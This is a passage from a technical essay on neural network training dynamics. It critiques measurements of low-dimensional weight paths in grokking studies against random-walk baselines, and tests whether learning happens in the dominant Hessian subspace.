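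To justify freezing a block, we need to test what it does. Setting it to zero in the trained model shows whether the final solution uses it. Training again with the block frozen, from the same starting weights and on the same batches, shows whether learning depends on updating it. If the two training runs have the same loss curve and the remaining blocks follow the same path, the reduced model describes well how the full model learns.

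## Modular arithmetic: measuring the dimension of a training path

For Markov chains and short stories, theorists could calculate from the data which way the weights would first move. Another method, which needs no prediction, is to record the weights during training and then count how many directions their path used. Two studies from February 2026 did this for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. For example, 90 + 10 = 3 modulo 97.

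Modular arithmetic is a popular test case because small transformers often show grokking on it. They soon answer all the training examples correctly, but their accuracy on unseen examples rises only much later, and quite suddenly.

### From checkpoints to principal components

The measurement has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, for instance every 100 training steps.
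2. Write each copy as one long row of numbers and stack the rows. A 128-by-128 matrix gives rows of 16,384 numbers.
3. Subtract the mean of each column, so that each row gives a position relative to the average point of the path.
4. Find the direction along which the rows vary most, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
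5. Divide the variance along each component by the total variance.

Suppose a model has two weights that start at zero, and training raises the first to 1 and then the second to 1. The three snapshots are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first principal component is the direction in which both weights grow equally, and it explains 75% of the variance. The second explains the other 25%. The two training steps were equal in size and at right angles, yet the first component looks three times as important as the second and points in a direction that neither step took.

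To turn these shares into a dimension, we need a cut-off. One common rule counts the components needed to explain 90% of the variance, which gives this path a dimension of two.

### Two studies of modular arithmetic

*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) studies transformers trained on 32-token sequences in which special markers precede some of the numbers. The model has to add only the marked numbers, modulo 8 or 16. The main models had only attention layers and a width of 128. Xu trained them from 20 random starts using plain SGD, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 64, and saved the weights every 100 steps.

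Xu analysed each query, key, value and output matrix separately and used the 90% rule. Each matrix has 16,384 entries, but the dimension of its training path was usually 3 or 4 and ranged from 3 to 5. The dimension was lower for value and output matrices than for query and key matrices. Different random starts gave similar dimensions but different directions. Preliminary runs on multiplication gave 4 to 6 dimensions, and models with MLPs showed no clear collapse to a few dimensions.

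The second study, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), used AdamW to train a two-layer transformer with MLPs and about 290,000 weights. The model receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and applies one of six operations modulo 97, such as a + b or a² + b². It grokked four of the six operations, on average after 1,900 to 3,400 steps. In those runs, a single component explained 68 to 83% of the variance of the attention weights. Xu called the movement "essentially one-dimensional" and compared it with random walks and with training runs without weight decay.

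The second result is surprising given the first, since these models do have MLPs. The studies also differ in task, optimizer, weight decay and the quantity they report, so we can't tell what causes the difference.

### A random walk also looks low-dimensional

A random walk takes an independent random step each time and has no preferred direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random steps are almost exactly at right angles, so a walk of 1,000 steps spans 1,000 dimensions. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that most of its variance lies in the first few components. For a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of

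6 / (π²k²).

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Running total | 60.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

The reason is that each step shifts every later snapshot. Snapshots close in time are therefore close in space, and most of the variance comes from slow changes over the whole walk. The position along component k follows a cosine wave with k half-periods. With n snapshots, its variance is proportional to

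1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)),

which is close to n²/(π²k²) when n is large. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, dividing by the total gives the formula for the shares.

The steps don't have to be random, as long as they are equally long and at right angles to each other. With n = 3, the expression gives 1 and 1/3, which are 75% and 25% of their total, as in the two-weight example. For the 100-by-100 matrix whose 10,000 entries grow one at a time, the first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, and the 90% rule gives a dimension of six instead of 10,000.

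Plots of the path can mislead in the same way. In a random walk, the first two components follow cos x and cos 2x. Since cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, so even a path with no structure should produce a smooth arc.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared random walks with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Over 1,500 consecutive steps in the middle of training, its path looked much like a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share. They concluded that the path resembled a random walk with drift, in which each step also includes a small constant movement in one direction. The classifier reached 71% accuracy, so a network can learn a great deal while its path resembles a random walk with drift.

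### How far the measurements exceed a random walk

The marker study did not compare its dimensions with those of a random walk. The same rule gives only six dimensions for a random walk, so finding three to five among 16,384 entries is less surprising than it looks. The range for multiplication, 4 to 6, includes the random-walk value. Random walks also give the same number of dimensions on every run, though in different directions, so the agreement between random starts does not rule out a random walk.

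The measured dimension also depends on the number of checkpoints. By the 90% rule, a random walk has three dimensions with five checkpoints, five with ten, and six with 20 or more. A low dimension early in training may therefore only mean that few checkpoints have been saved.

Xu did use a random control for a related question. Taking a gradient step on batch A and then on batch B gives slightly different weights from taking them in the opposite order. Early in training, the part of this difference inside the principal subspace was about ten times as long as the part inside a random subspace of the same dimension. Late in training, it was about twice as long. The principal directions are therefore not arbitrary. But they come from accumulated gradient steps, so we should expect some alignment with other gradient effects. The control also doesn't test whether the dimension itself is unusually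 low.

The second study did compare its result with random walks. Xu reports that the first component's share was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk value, but does not explain how the walks were constructed. The share exceeds the theoretical 61% by 7 to 22 percentage points.

This excess sounds larger than it is when expressed in standard deviations. For random walks with 30 snapshots and 16,384 dimensions, the standard deviation of the first component's share is about 0.3 percentage points, so a share of 63% would already be about seven standard deviations above the average.

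A little drift is enough to produce the measured values. With 30 snapshots, a drift one eighth as long as each random step raises the first component's share to 68%, and a drift three tenths as long raises it to 83%. In both cases the path still spans 29 dimensions. A drift of one fifth has a similar effect on the 90% rule:

| Path | Share of the first component | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|
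| Random walk | 61% | 6 |
| Random walk with a drift of one fifth, 50 snapshots | 80% | 3 |
| Marker sums, attention-only models | – | 3 to 5 |
| Operations modulo 97, runs that grokked | 68–83% | – |

Any training run that makes steady progress has some drift, so beating a pure random walk is evidence that the weights keep moving in some direction, but not that they stay close to a line or a small subspace. A stricter comparison would use random walks with drift, or at least walks whose step lengths match the actual run's, since steps often shrink during training.

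### What changes if we don't subtract the mean

Some researchers skip the third step of the measurement and describe each snapshot by its displacement from the start. This keeps the overall drift in the analysis, but it also raises the share of variation that the first component explains for a random walk to 8/π², or 81%. Two components are then enough to explain 90% of a random walk's variation.

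*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) used this version on a language model with 51 million weights, trained on short stories with AdamW. In each of the model's eight layers, the first component explained 78 to 81% of the squared displacement. Xu interpreted this as a dominant direction created by the optimizer, but a random walk would give the same result.

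Xu's other evidence is that gradients from single batches hardly align with this direction, while movement over 200 steps aligns more closely, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.32 early in training. Some of this alignment is automatic, because the direction is fitted to those same movements. In a random walk of 50 steps, the cosine starts at about 0.2 and then falls. The highest measured values are above this, so there is probably some real drift, but the comparison with single gradients exaggerates it.

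### Drift from weight decay

Weight decay can create a dominant direction without any learning. At each step, it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. By itself, this moves the weights along a straight line towards zero, so one component explains 100% of the variance.

In the study of operations modulo 97, the factor was 0.999 per step. A weight that received no gradient would keep only 5% of its starting value after 3,000 steps, about the time the model took to grok addition. The large first component may therefore partly reflect the random starting weights shrinking away. We could test this by removing the part of every snapshot that lies along the starting weights and repeating the analysis.

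Xu found that the first component also had a moderately high share in the runs without weight decay, but this doesn't settle the question, because those runs can also differ from the grokking runs in length and number of snapshots. Training stopped early only once a model had generalized, so runs that didn't generalize could last up to 200,000 steps, while the grokking runs ended after a few thousand.

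*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a later study, reports that weight decay had the opposite effect in models that learn several operations at once. With three operations, the first component explained about 70 to 80% of the variance without weight decay and only 50 to 55% with it. Only the models with weight decay generalized, so a path closer to a straight line does not show that a model is learning to generalize.

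The language-model study contains an extreme example. Xu retrained the model with SGD and compared the paths between steps 600 and 2,000:

| Optimizer | Final validation loss | Share of the first component | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 61.5% | 113.7 |
| SGD | 8.12 | 100.0% | 40.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 100.0% | 54.2 |

Weight decay alone would explain both SGD paths. If the 25 million weights in the analysis start with a standard deviation of 0.02, as is usual for this kind of model, the weight vector has a length of about 100. At the learning rates and decay settings used, weight decay would reduce that length by about 40 without momentum and 55 with it, almost exactly the distances that Xu measured. The paths are probably one-dimensional because the random starting weights are shrinking toward zero while the model learns little.

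### Small components can carry the computation

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how far the weights move along them, which may be only weakly related to how much those directions affect the output. In label recall with eight pairs, α accounts for only about 1% of the squared displacement after 68 units of time, but the induction head can't form without α.

The directions in which the weights move most can be the ones that affect the loss least. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed random walks in a bowl-shaped loss, where the gradient pulls the weights back towards the bottom. This pull soon limits movement in steep directions, while the weights keep wandering in flat ones. After enough steps, the flat directions dominate the principal components, even if there are relatively few of them.

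Xu tested the importance of small components directly, in models that learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. The test took the starting weights, added back only the first few components of the total displacement, and measured accuracy on unseen examples. These are the results for one run, without subtracting the mean:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, addition | Accuracy, multiplication |
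|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Random guessing would give about 1% accuracy. The first component covers 95% of the variance, but the model is nearly useless with that component alone. Components four to seven cover 1.3% of the variance and raise accuracy from about 36% to over 96%. The path therefore looks one-dimensional when measured by variance, even though the model needs about seven dimensions to perform the task well.

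Xu interprets the first component as a record of memorization. To check this, we would have to test the rebuilt model on its training examples, because low accuracy on unseen examples could also mean that the model has learned nothing.

The share of variance is also a poor predictor of how much an error lowers accuracy. When Xu scaled the total displacement by 0.95, an error of only 0.25% of its squared length, accuracy fell to about 1%. Keeping five components omits more of the variance but lowers accuracy far less.

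Constrained training also tests whether the leading directions are enough. In the earlier study of single operations, Xu collected the first two components of each of the eight attention matrices and, from step 500 onwards, kept only the part of the gradient that lay in these 16 directions. None of the 12 runs generalized. Random sets of 16 directions also failed. In label recall, by contrast, three directions chosen from theory were enough to learn the task.

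Xu also tried a milder version, which shrank the part of the gradient outside the 16 directions by 25 to 75% instead of removing it. This delayed grokking when the directions were principal components but had almost no effect when they were random. Xu took the difference as evidence that grokking depends specifically on the principal directions. But the random version is a weak control. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this version shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. Adam's scaling cancels this uniform shrinking, so the random version would have had little effect whatever role the principal directions play.

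### Measuring losses instead of weights

Principal component analysis can also describe how a model's behaviour changes. Olsson and colleagues applied it to losses instead of weights and found that, in models with at least two layers, the path of losses turned sharply while induction heads were forming. This showed that the models' predictions had started to change in a new way.

We can't infer the dimension of the path of weights from the dimension of the path of losses. Rotating the query and key matrices together changes many weights but leaves every loss unchanged, and so does weight decay in a block that has no effect on the output. Conversely, the scaling test showed that moving the weights slightly can change almost every answer.

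A straight path of weights can also produce a curved path of losses. Suppose a model has one weight w and two examples, with losses (1 − w)² and (2 − w)². As w grows from 0 to 1, the weight moves along a line, but the ratio between the rates at which the two losses fall changes, so the path of losses curves and spans two dimensions.

A bend in a plot of losses calls for the same caution as a bend in a plot of weights, since even a random walk traces a parabola in such plots. Olsson and colleagues have stronger evidence because independent signs of the same change coincided with the bend. Attention patterns typical of induction heads appeared, and the models became better at using earlier parts of the text.

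## Where the gradient points and where learning happens

In the models of modular arithmetic, the direction in which the weights moved furthest contributed little to accuracy. Similarly, almost all of the gradient in a single training step can lie in directions that bring no lasting progress, with the progress coming from the small remainder.

Researchers found this by testing the claim that learning happens in a tiny subspace. The claim seemed to follow from a measurement showing that gradients lie mostly in that subspace.

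### The dominant subspace

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the remaining directions make up the bulk.

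Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers with SGD and measured how much of the squared gradient lies in the dominant subspace. In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18, the share started low and soon rose close to 100%. After about 100 steps the dominant subspace changed little, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept drifting. The number of large eigenvalues depended on the task, and fell to two when the researchers relabelled the ten handwritten digits as even or odd.

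For a wider range of models, they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine between the gradient g and the product Hg, where H is the Hessian. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99. This is weaker evidence, because the cosine is also 1 when the gradient lies along a single eigenvector with a small positive eigenvalue.

A small step against the gradient lowers the loss by about η|g|². If nearly all of |g|² lies in the dominant subspace, a step that uses only that part should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen mostly in this subspace, but warned that the argument assumes a linear approximation. They also warned that training with the projected gradient might change the dynamics, which they left for later work to test.

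The claim does hold in their solvable example, a linear classifier for two tight clusters of points. If each point has d coordinates, the model has 2d weights, and the loss is exactly flat in all but two directions. The gradient has no component in the flat directions, so no learning happens there. In a real network, though, the loss may slope slightly in the bulk directions, and a slight slope can matter over thousands of steps.

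### Projecting the updates

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran the missing test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*. Their transformer had two layers, eight heads and a width of 64. It classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, so its dominant subspace had only two dimensions. They used batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.001.

They first trained the model normally until the dominant part of the gradient was, on a running average, more than 95% as long as the whole gradient. This is about 90% of the squared length, the measure Gur-Ari and colleagues used. Training accuracy was then 69%, so the model still had plenty to learn.

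From that point on, they kept only the part of each update that lay in the dominant subspace. The loss stopped falling, and in longer runs it slowly rose. When they instead removed the dominant part and kept the rest, the loss fell about as well as in normal training. They recomputed the subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the first result.

A fully connected network and a convolutional network behaved the same way on 5,000 images each. The convolutional network had reached 53% accuracy on ten classes by the switch. Training inside the dominant subspace also failed with a cross-entropy loss and in the standard image networks VGG11 and ResNet8.

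### An example with two variables

Two weights are enough to reproduce this. Let

L(x, y) = (100x² + y²)/2.

This loss is a valley with steep walls along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so x is the dominant direction. At x = 0.1 and y = 1, the slopes are 10 and 1, so x accounts for 100/101 (99%) of the squared gradient. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent gives

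```
x_new = x − 0.02 · 100x = −x
y_new = y − 0.02 · y    = 0.98y
```

So x jumps between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, and its contribution to the loss never changes. All the progress is in y, which shrinks by 2% per step. After 100 steps, y is 0.13, and x accounts for 99.98% of the squared gradient.

The linear approximation predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 0.02 × 101 = 2.02, although the total loss is only 1. The curvature term adds back 2.0002, so the loss falls by only 0.0198, entirely from y.

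Restricting the updates to one variable gives the following losses after 100 steps:

| Variables that move | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.509 | 0.067 |
| x only | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| y only | 0.509 | 0.567 |

The column for 0.02 matches the pattern in the networks, where removing the dominant direction makes no difference and keeping only that direction stops all progress. With a step size of 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, which removes half of the loss, and training only y leaves that half in place. Removing the dominant direction is therefore harmless only when normal training makes no progress along it either. Song and colleagues started their projections after the gradient had aligned with the dominant subspace, so their results don't show that the dominant directions are useless from the beginning.

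### Large steps and noisy batches

The example oscillates because the step size is exactly 2/100, the stability limit for a curvature of 100. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on the full dataset with large steps. Once the steepest curvature reached about 2/η, the gradient aligned with the dominant subspace. Training only inside that subspace failed again.

In their main experiments the steps were smaller, and the alignment came from batch noise. Switching the fully connected network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent quickly reduced the dominant share of the gradient to almost zero, and switching the other way restored it just as quickly. Smaller batches also increased this share, as did adding random noise to full-batch training. Yet the weights followed nearly the same path with and without the noise, so two runs can stay close together while their gradients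 are almost perpendicular.

Song and colleagues always measured this share with the full-dataset gradient, so noise affected it only through the weights, which SGD had pushed slightly up the valley walls, where the slope is steep. They illustrated this with the loss (1000x² + y²)/2, which they split into two examples by adding 100xy to one and subtracting it from the other. With a step size of 0.0001, each step on a randomly chosen example pushes x up or down by 0.01y, while the slope pulls it back by 10%. These effects balance when x is at a typical distance of 0.023y from the valley floor. The slope along x is then about 23 times the slope along y, so x accounts for about 99.8% of the squared gradient, even though the downhill steps along x on average only undo the random pushes.

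Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when a projected step lowers a quadratic loss. For a single direction with curvature λ, slope g and noise of variance κ² in that slope, their condition reduces to

```
η < (2/λ) · g² / (g² + κ²).
```

Without noise, the step-size limit in the two-variable example is 0.02 for x and 2 for y. Any step size between the two raises the loss along x and lowers it along y. If the noise is as large as the slope, each limit halves. Close to the valley floor, the slope along x is tiny compared with the noise, so even a very small step raises the expected loss.

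Deng and colleagues also explain why the dominant share can fall early in training and rise later. If the weights start far from the minimum along the steep directions, they first move down those directions, where the slopes shrink fastest. Later, noise keeps the weights slightly away from that minimum. Simulations with 500 weights and 50 dominant directions showed both phases. The theory assumes that the curvature never changes, so it can't describe a network whose dominant subspace rotates. It also assumes that the fraction of dominant directions stays fixed as the model grows, whereas the transformer had only two dominant directions.

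*DOME* (2025) applies these results by treating the steep directions as a nuisance to filter out. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the gradient lies along each one instead of by curvature. In the two-variable example, both rankings would select x at the start. But with a step size of 0.005, x halves at every step, and after ten steps y would account for 99.99% of the squared gradient. The gradient ranking would then select y, while the curvature ranking would still select x.

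### What momentum and Adam change

Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. With a coefficient of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size. A gradient that changes sign at every step partly cancels and shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about half its size. Momentum should therefore speed up movement along the valley floor and reduce movement between the walls.

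To test this in the transformer, Song and colleagues calculated effective learning rates. These are the rates at which plain gradient descent would have moved the weights equally far along each part of the gradient. The averages cover the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Effective rate, dominant part | Effective rate, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
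| With momentum | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

For gradient descent with momentum, the simple calculation predicts effective rates of 0.005 and 0.1, close to the measured averages, although the dominant rate varied widely between steps. Training was faster when the effective rate in the bulk was higher. Adam's updates were also less aligned with the dominant subspace than those of SGD. In the fully connected network, only 5 to 50% of the length of an Adam update lay in that subspace. Keeping only this part of the update still stopped the loss from falling.

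The dominant part does affect the curvature. When Song and colleagues removed it from SGD updates, the largest eigenvalues rose faster than in normal training. With large full-batch steps, the largest eigenvalue exceeded 2/η, so an optimizer that permanently ignores the dominant directions could reach a region where ordinary training is unstable.

### Apparent drift

Even if most of each gradient lies in a small subspace, that subspace may change within a few steps. This matters for GaLore, which saves memory by running Adam on only part of the gradient. For each weight matrix, it keeps the gradient's strongest directions, often 128 of them, and selects new ones at regular intervals.

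*Ori* (2026) reports how much these directions change in a language model with 60 million weights. Subspaces ten steps apart had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.75, where 1 means they are the same. An overlap below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the subspace moved, since two noisy estimates of a fixed subspace also differ.

*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) separated the two explanations by comparing estimates from the same step. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (perpendicular), subspaces estimated from two halves of one batch were 0.73 apart, while those estimated a full GaLore interval apart were 0.74 apart. Nearly all the apparent drift was therefore sampling error. Only about 39 of the 128 directions appeared reliably in both halves.

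The unreliable directions still contain signal. If they held only noise, averaging 64 batches would make them eight times weaker, but they became only about 2.5 to 4 times weaker. Thomas concludes that the gradient has a small reproducible core and a long tail of directions with similar strengths. The batch largely determines which of these tail directions make the top 128.

GaLore still works, though it kept only about 70% of the squared gradient at each step in a model with a billion weights. Its directions keep changing, so its updates can cover far more than 128 directions over a whole run. The transformer's two dominant directions held more than 90% of the squared gradient, but they were not enough to train it.

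The overall direction of training can also turn slowly, so similarity over short periods doesn't guarantee that a direction will last for the whole run. In a language model with 51 million weights, Xu found that the main direction of movement had a cosine of about 0.8 between neighbouring windows of training, but turned by about 71 degrees between the first 4,000 steps and the next 6,000.

### Recovering a forgotten task

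In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) asked whether a subspace measured at one checkpoint is enough for many steps of learning. They trained a four-layer transformer with about 500,000 weights to copy, reverse, sort and add sequences of digits. After 20,000 steps on all four tasks, they trained it on one task for 10,000 more, by which point it had largely forgotten at least one of the others. They then trained it on all four tasks again for up to 100 steps and studied how the weights moved as performance on the forgotten task recovered.

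At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated gradients for one task on many batches and found the directions that contained most of the gradients' variation. Two to eight directions covered 90% of it. They then tried to recover sorting while restricting updates to the subspace measured just before recovery began. Accuracy reached 10%, compared with 30% for unconstrained training. Restricting updates to a subspace measured before the forgetting gave 7%.

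Over the 100 steps, the overlap between the current subspace and the first one fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. The initial 1.0 comes from comparing an estimate with itself, so the fall includes sampling error as well as movement of the subspace. A second estimate at step 0, from different batches, would show how much of the fall is due to each.

A repeat of the experiment used adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen language model, in six runs on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. The first ten recovery steps spanned a subspace that contained about three quarters of the squared displacement over all 50 steps. If the steps had been equally long and at right angles to one another, that subspace would have contained 20%. The subspace built from the gradients at the start contained only 15%.

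To compare the subspaces, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made random changes of equal length inside each one and recorded the best result. An appendix also reports 50 steps of gradient descent inside each subspace. These are the average gains in accuracy:

| Subspace | Share of the displacement | Best random change | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten steps of the path | 75% | 0.165 | 0.012 |
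| Whole path | 100% | 0.134 | 0.012 |
| Gradients at the start | 15% | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| No constraint | 100% | – | 0.060 |

The two tests rank the subspaces in opposite order. Random changes work much better in the subspace from the unconstrained training path, as expected. The typical gain from a random change in an r-dimensional subspace is proportional to the length of the useful direction's projection onto the subspace, divided by √r, which favours a small subspace that contains most of that direction. Gradient descent does almost as well in the subspace from the starting gradients as it does without constraints, even though that subspace contains little of the unconstrained path.

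Descent restricted to the subspace spanned by the whole path does poorly, even though that subspace contains the end point of the recovery. One possible reason is that batch noise or an optimizer such as Adam may have kept the steps from following the average gradient closely. The subspace would then contain only a small part of the gradient, and projected descent would be slow. Consistent with this, the span of g, Hg, H²g and H³g at the start contained only about 11% of the displacement.

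Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko consider descent inside a fixed subspace too artificial to reveal much about the geometry. But their result on the synthetic transformer relies on the same kind of test, so it is hard to accept that result and dismiss the test. Random search clearly works better along the path. Gradient descent needed a different subspace from the one at the start in the synthetic transformer, but hardly did in the adapters. All the gains in the adapters were small, and even unconstrained descent ended at about 10% accuracy.

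It is unclear whether the gradients for one task have a low dimension in large models. A low measured dimension may only reflect the small number of batches. As a control, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced each gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the calculation. The real gradients had a clearly lower dimension than the random ones in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but almost the same dimension in one with 7 billion. They also acknowledge that they tested only two pairs of tasks with adapters, and that building a subspace from the recovery path requires running the recovery first.

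### Controls for three different tests

A subspace can contain most of the gradient, stay in place during training, or be sufficient for training, and none of these properties implies the others. The dominant subspace of an image classifier contains most of the gradient and stays in place, but it isn't sufficient for training. GaLore's subspaces contain most of the gradient and are sufficient for training, but they keep changing. In label recall, three fixed directions were enough to learn the task.

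To check a measurement of the gradient's share, we can take some full-batch steps with a small learning rate and then measure again. If the share drops sharply, it came from noise or oscillation. This is a better control than a small random subspace, which is again too weak. It is also better than using the full-dataset gradient alone, because noise may already have moved the weights up a direction in which the loss is steep.

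To test whether a subspace moves between checkpoints, we first need to estimate it twice at the same checkpoint, using separate batches. These two estimates differ only because of sampling noise, so a difference between checkpoints is evidence of movement only if it is larger. Random subspaces of the same dimension show how much overlap to expect by chance.

Training inside a subspace, like freezing a block, needs a matching unconstrained run for comparison. The other controls are runs in a random subspace and in everything outside the chosen one. Each run needs its own step-size search, as the two-variable example shows. A subspace built from a training path should use the path of a separate run, because a path always lies in its own span. It also matters whether the subspace stays fixed or changes at every step, since GaLore can learn over time in directions that no single one of its subspaces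 contains.
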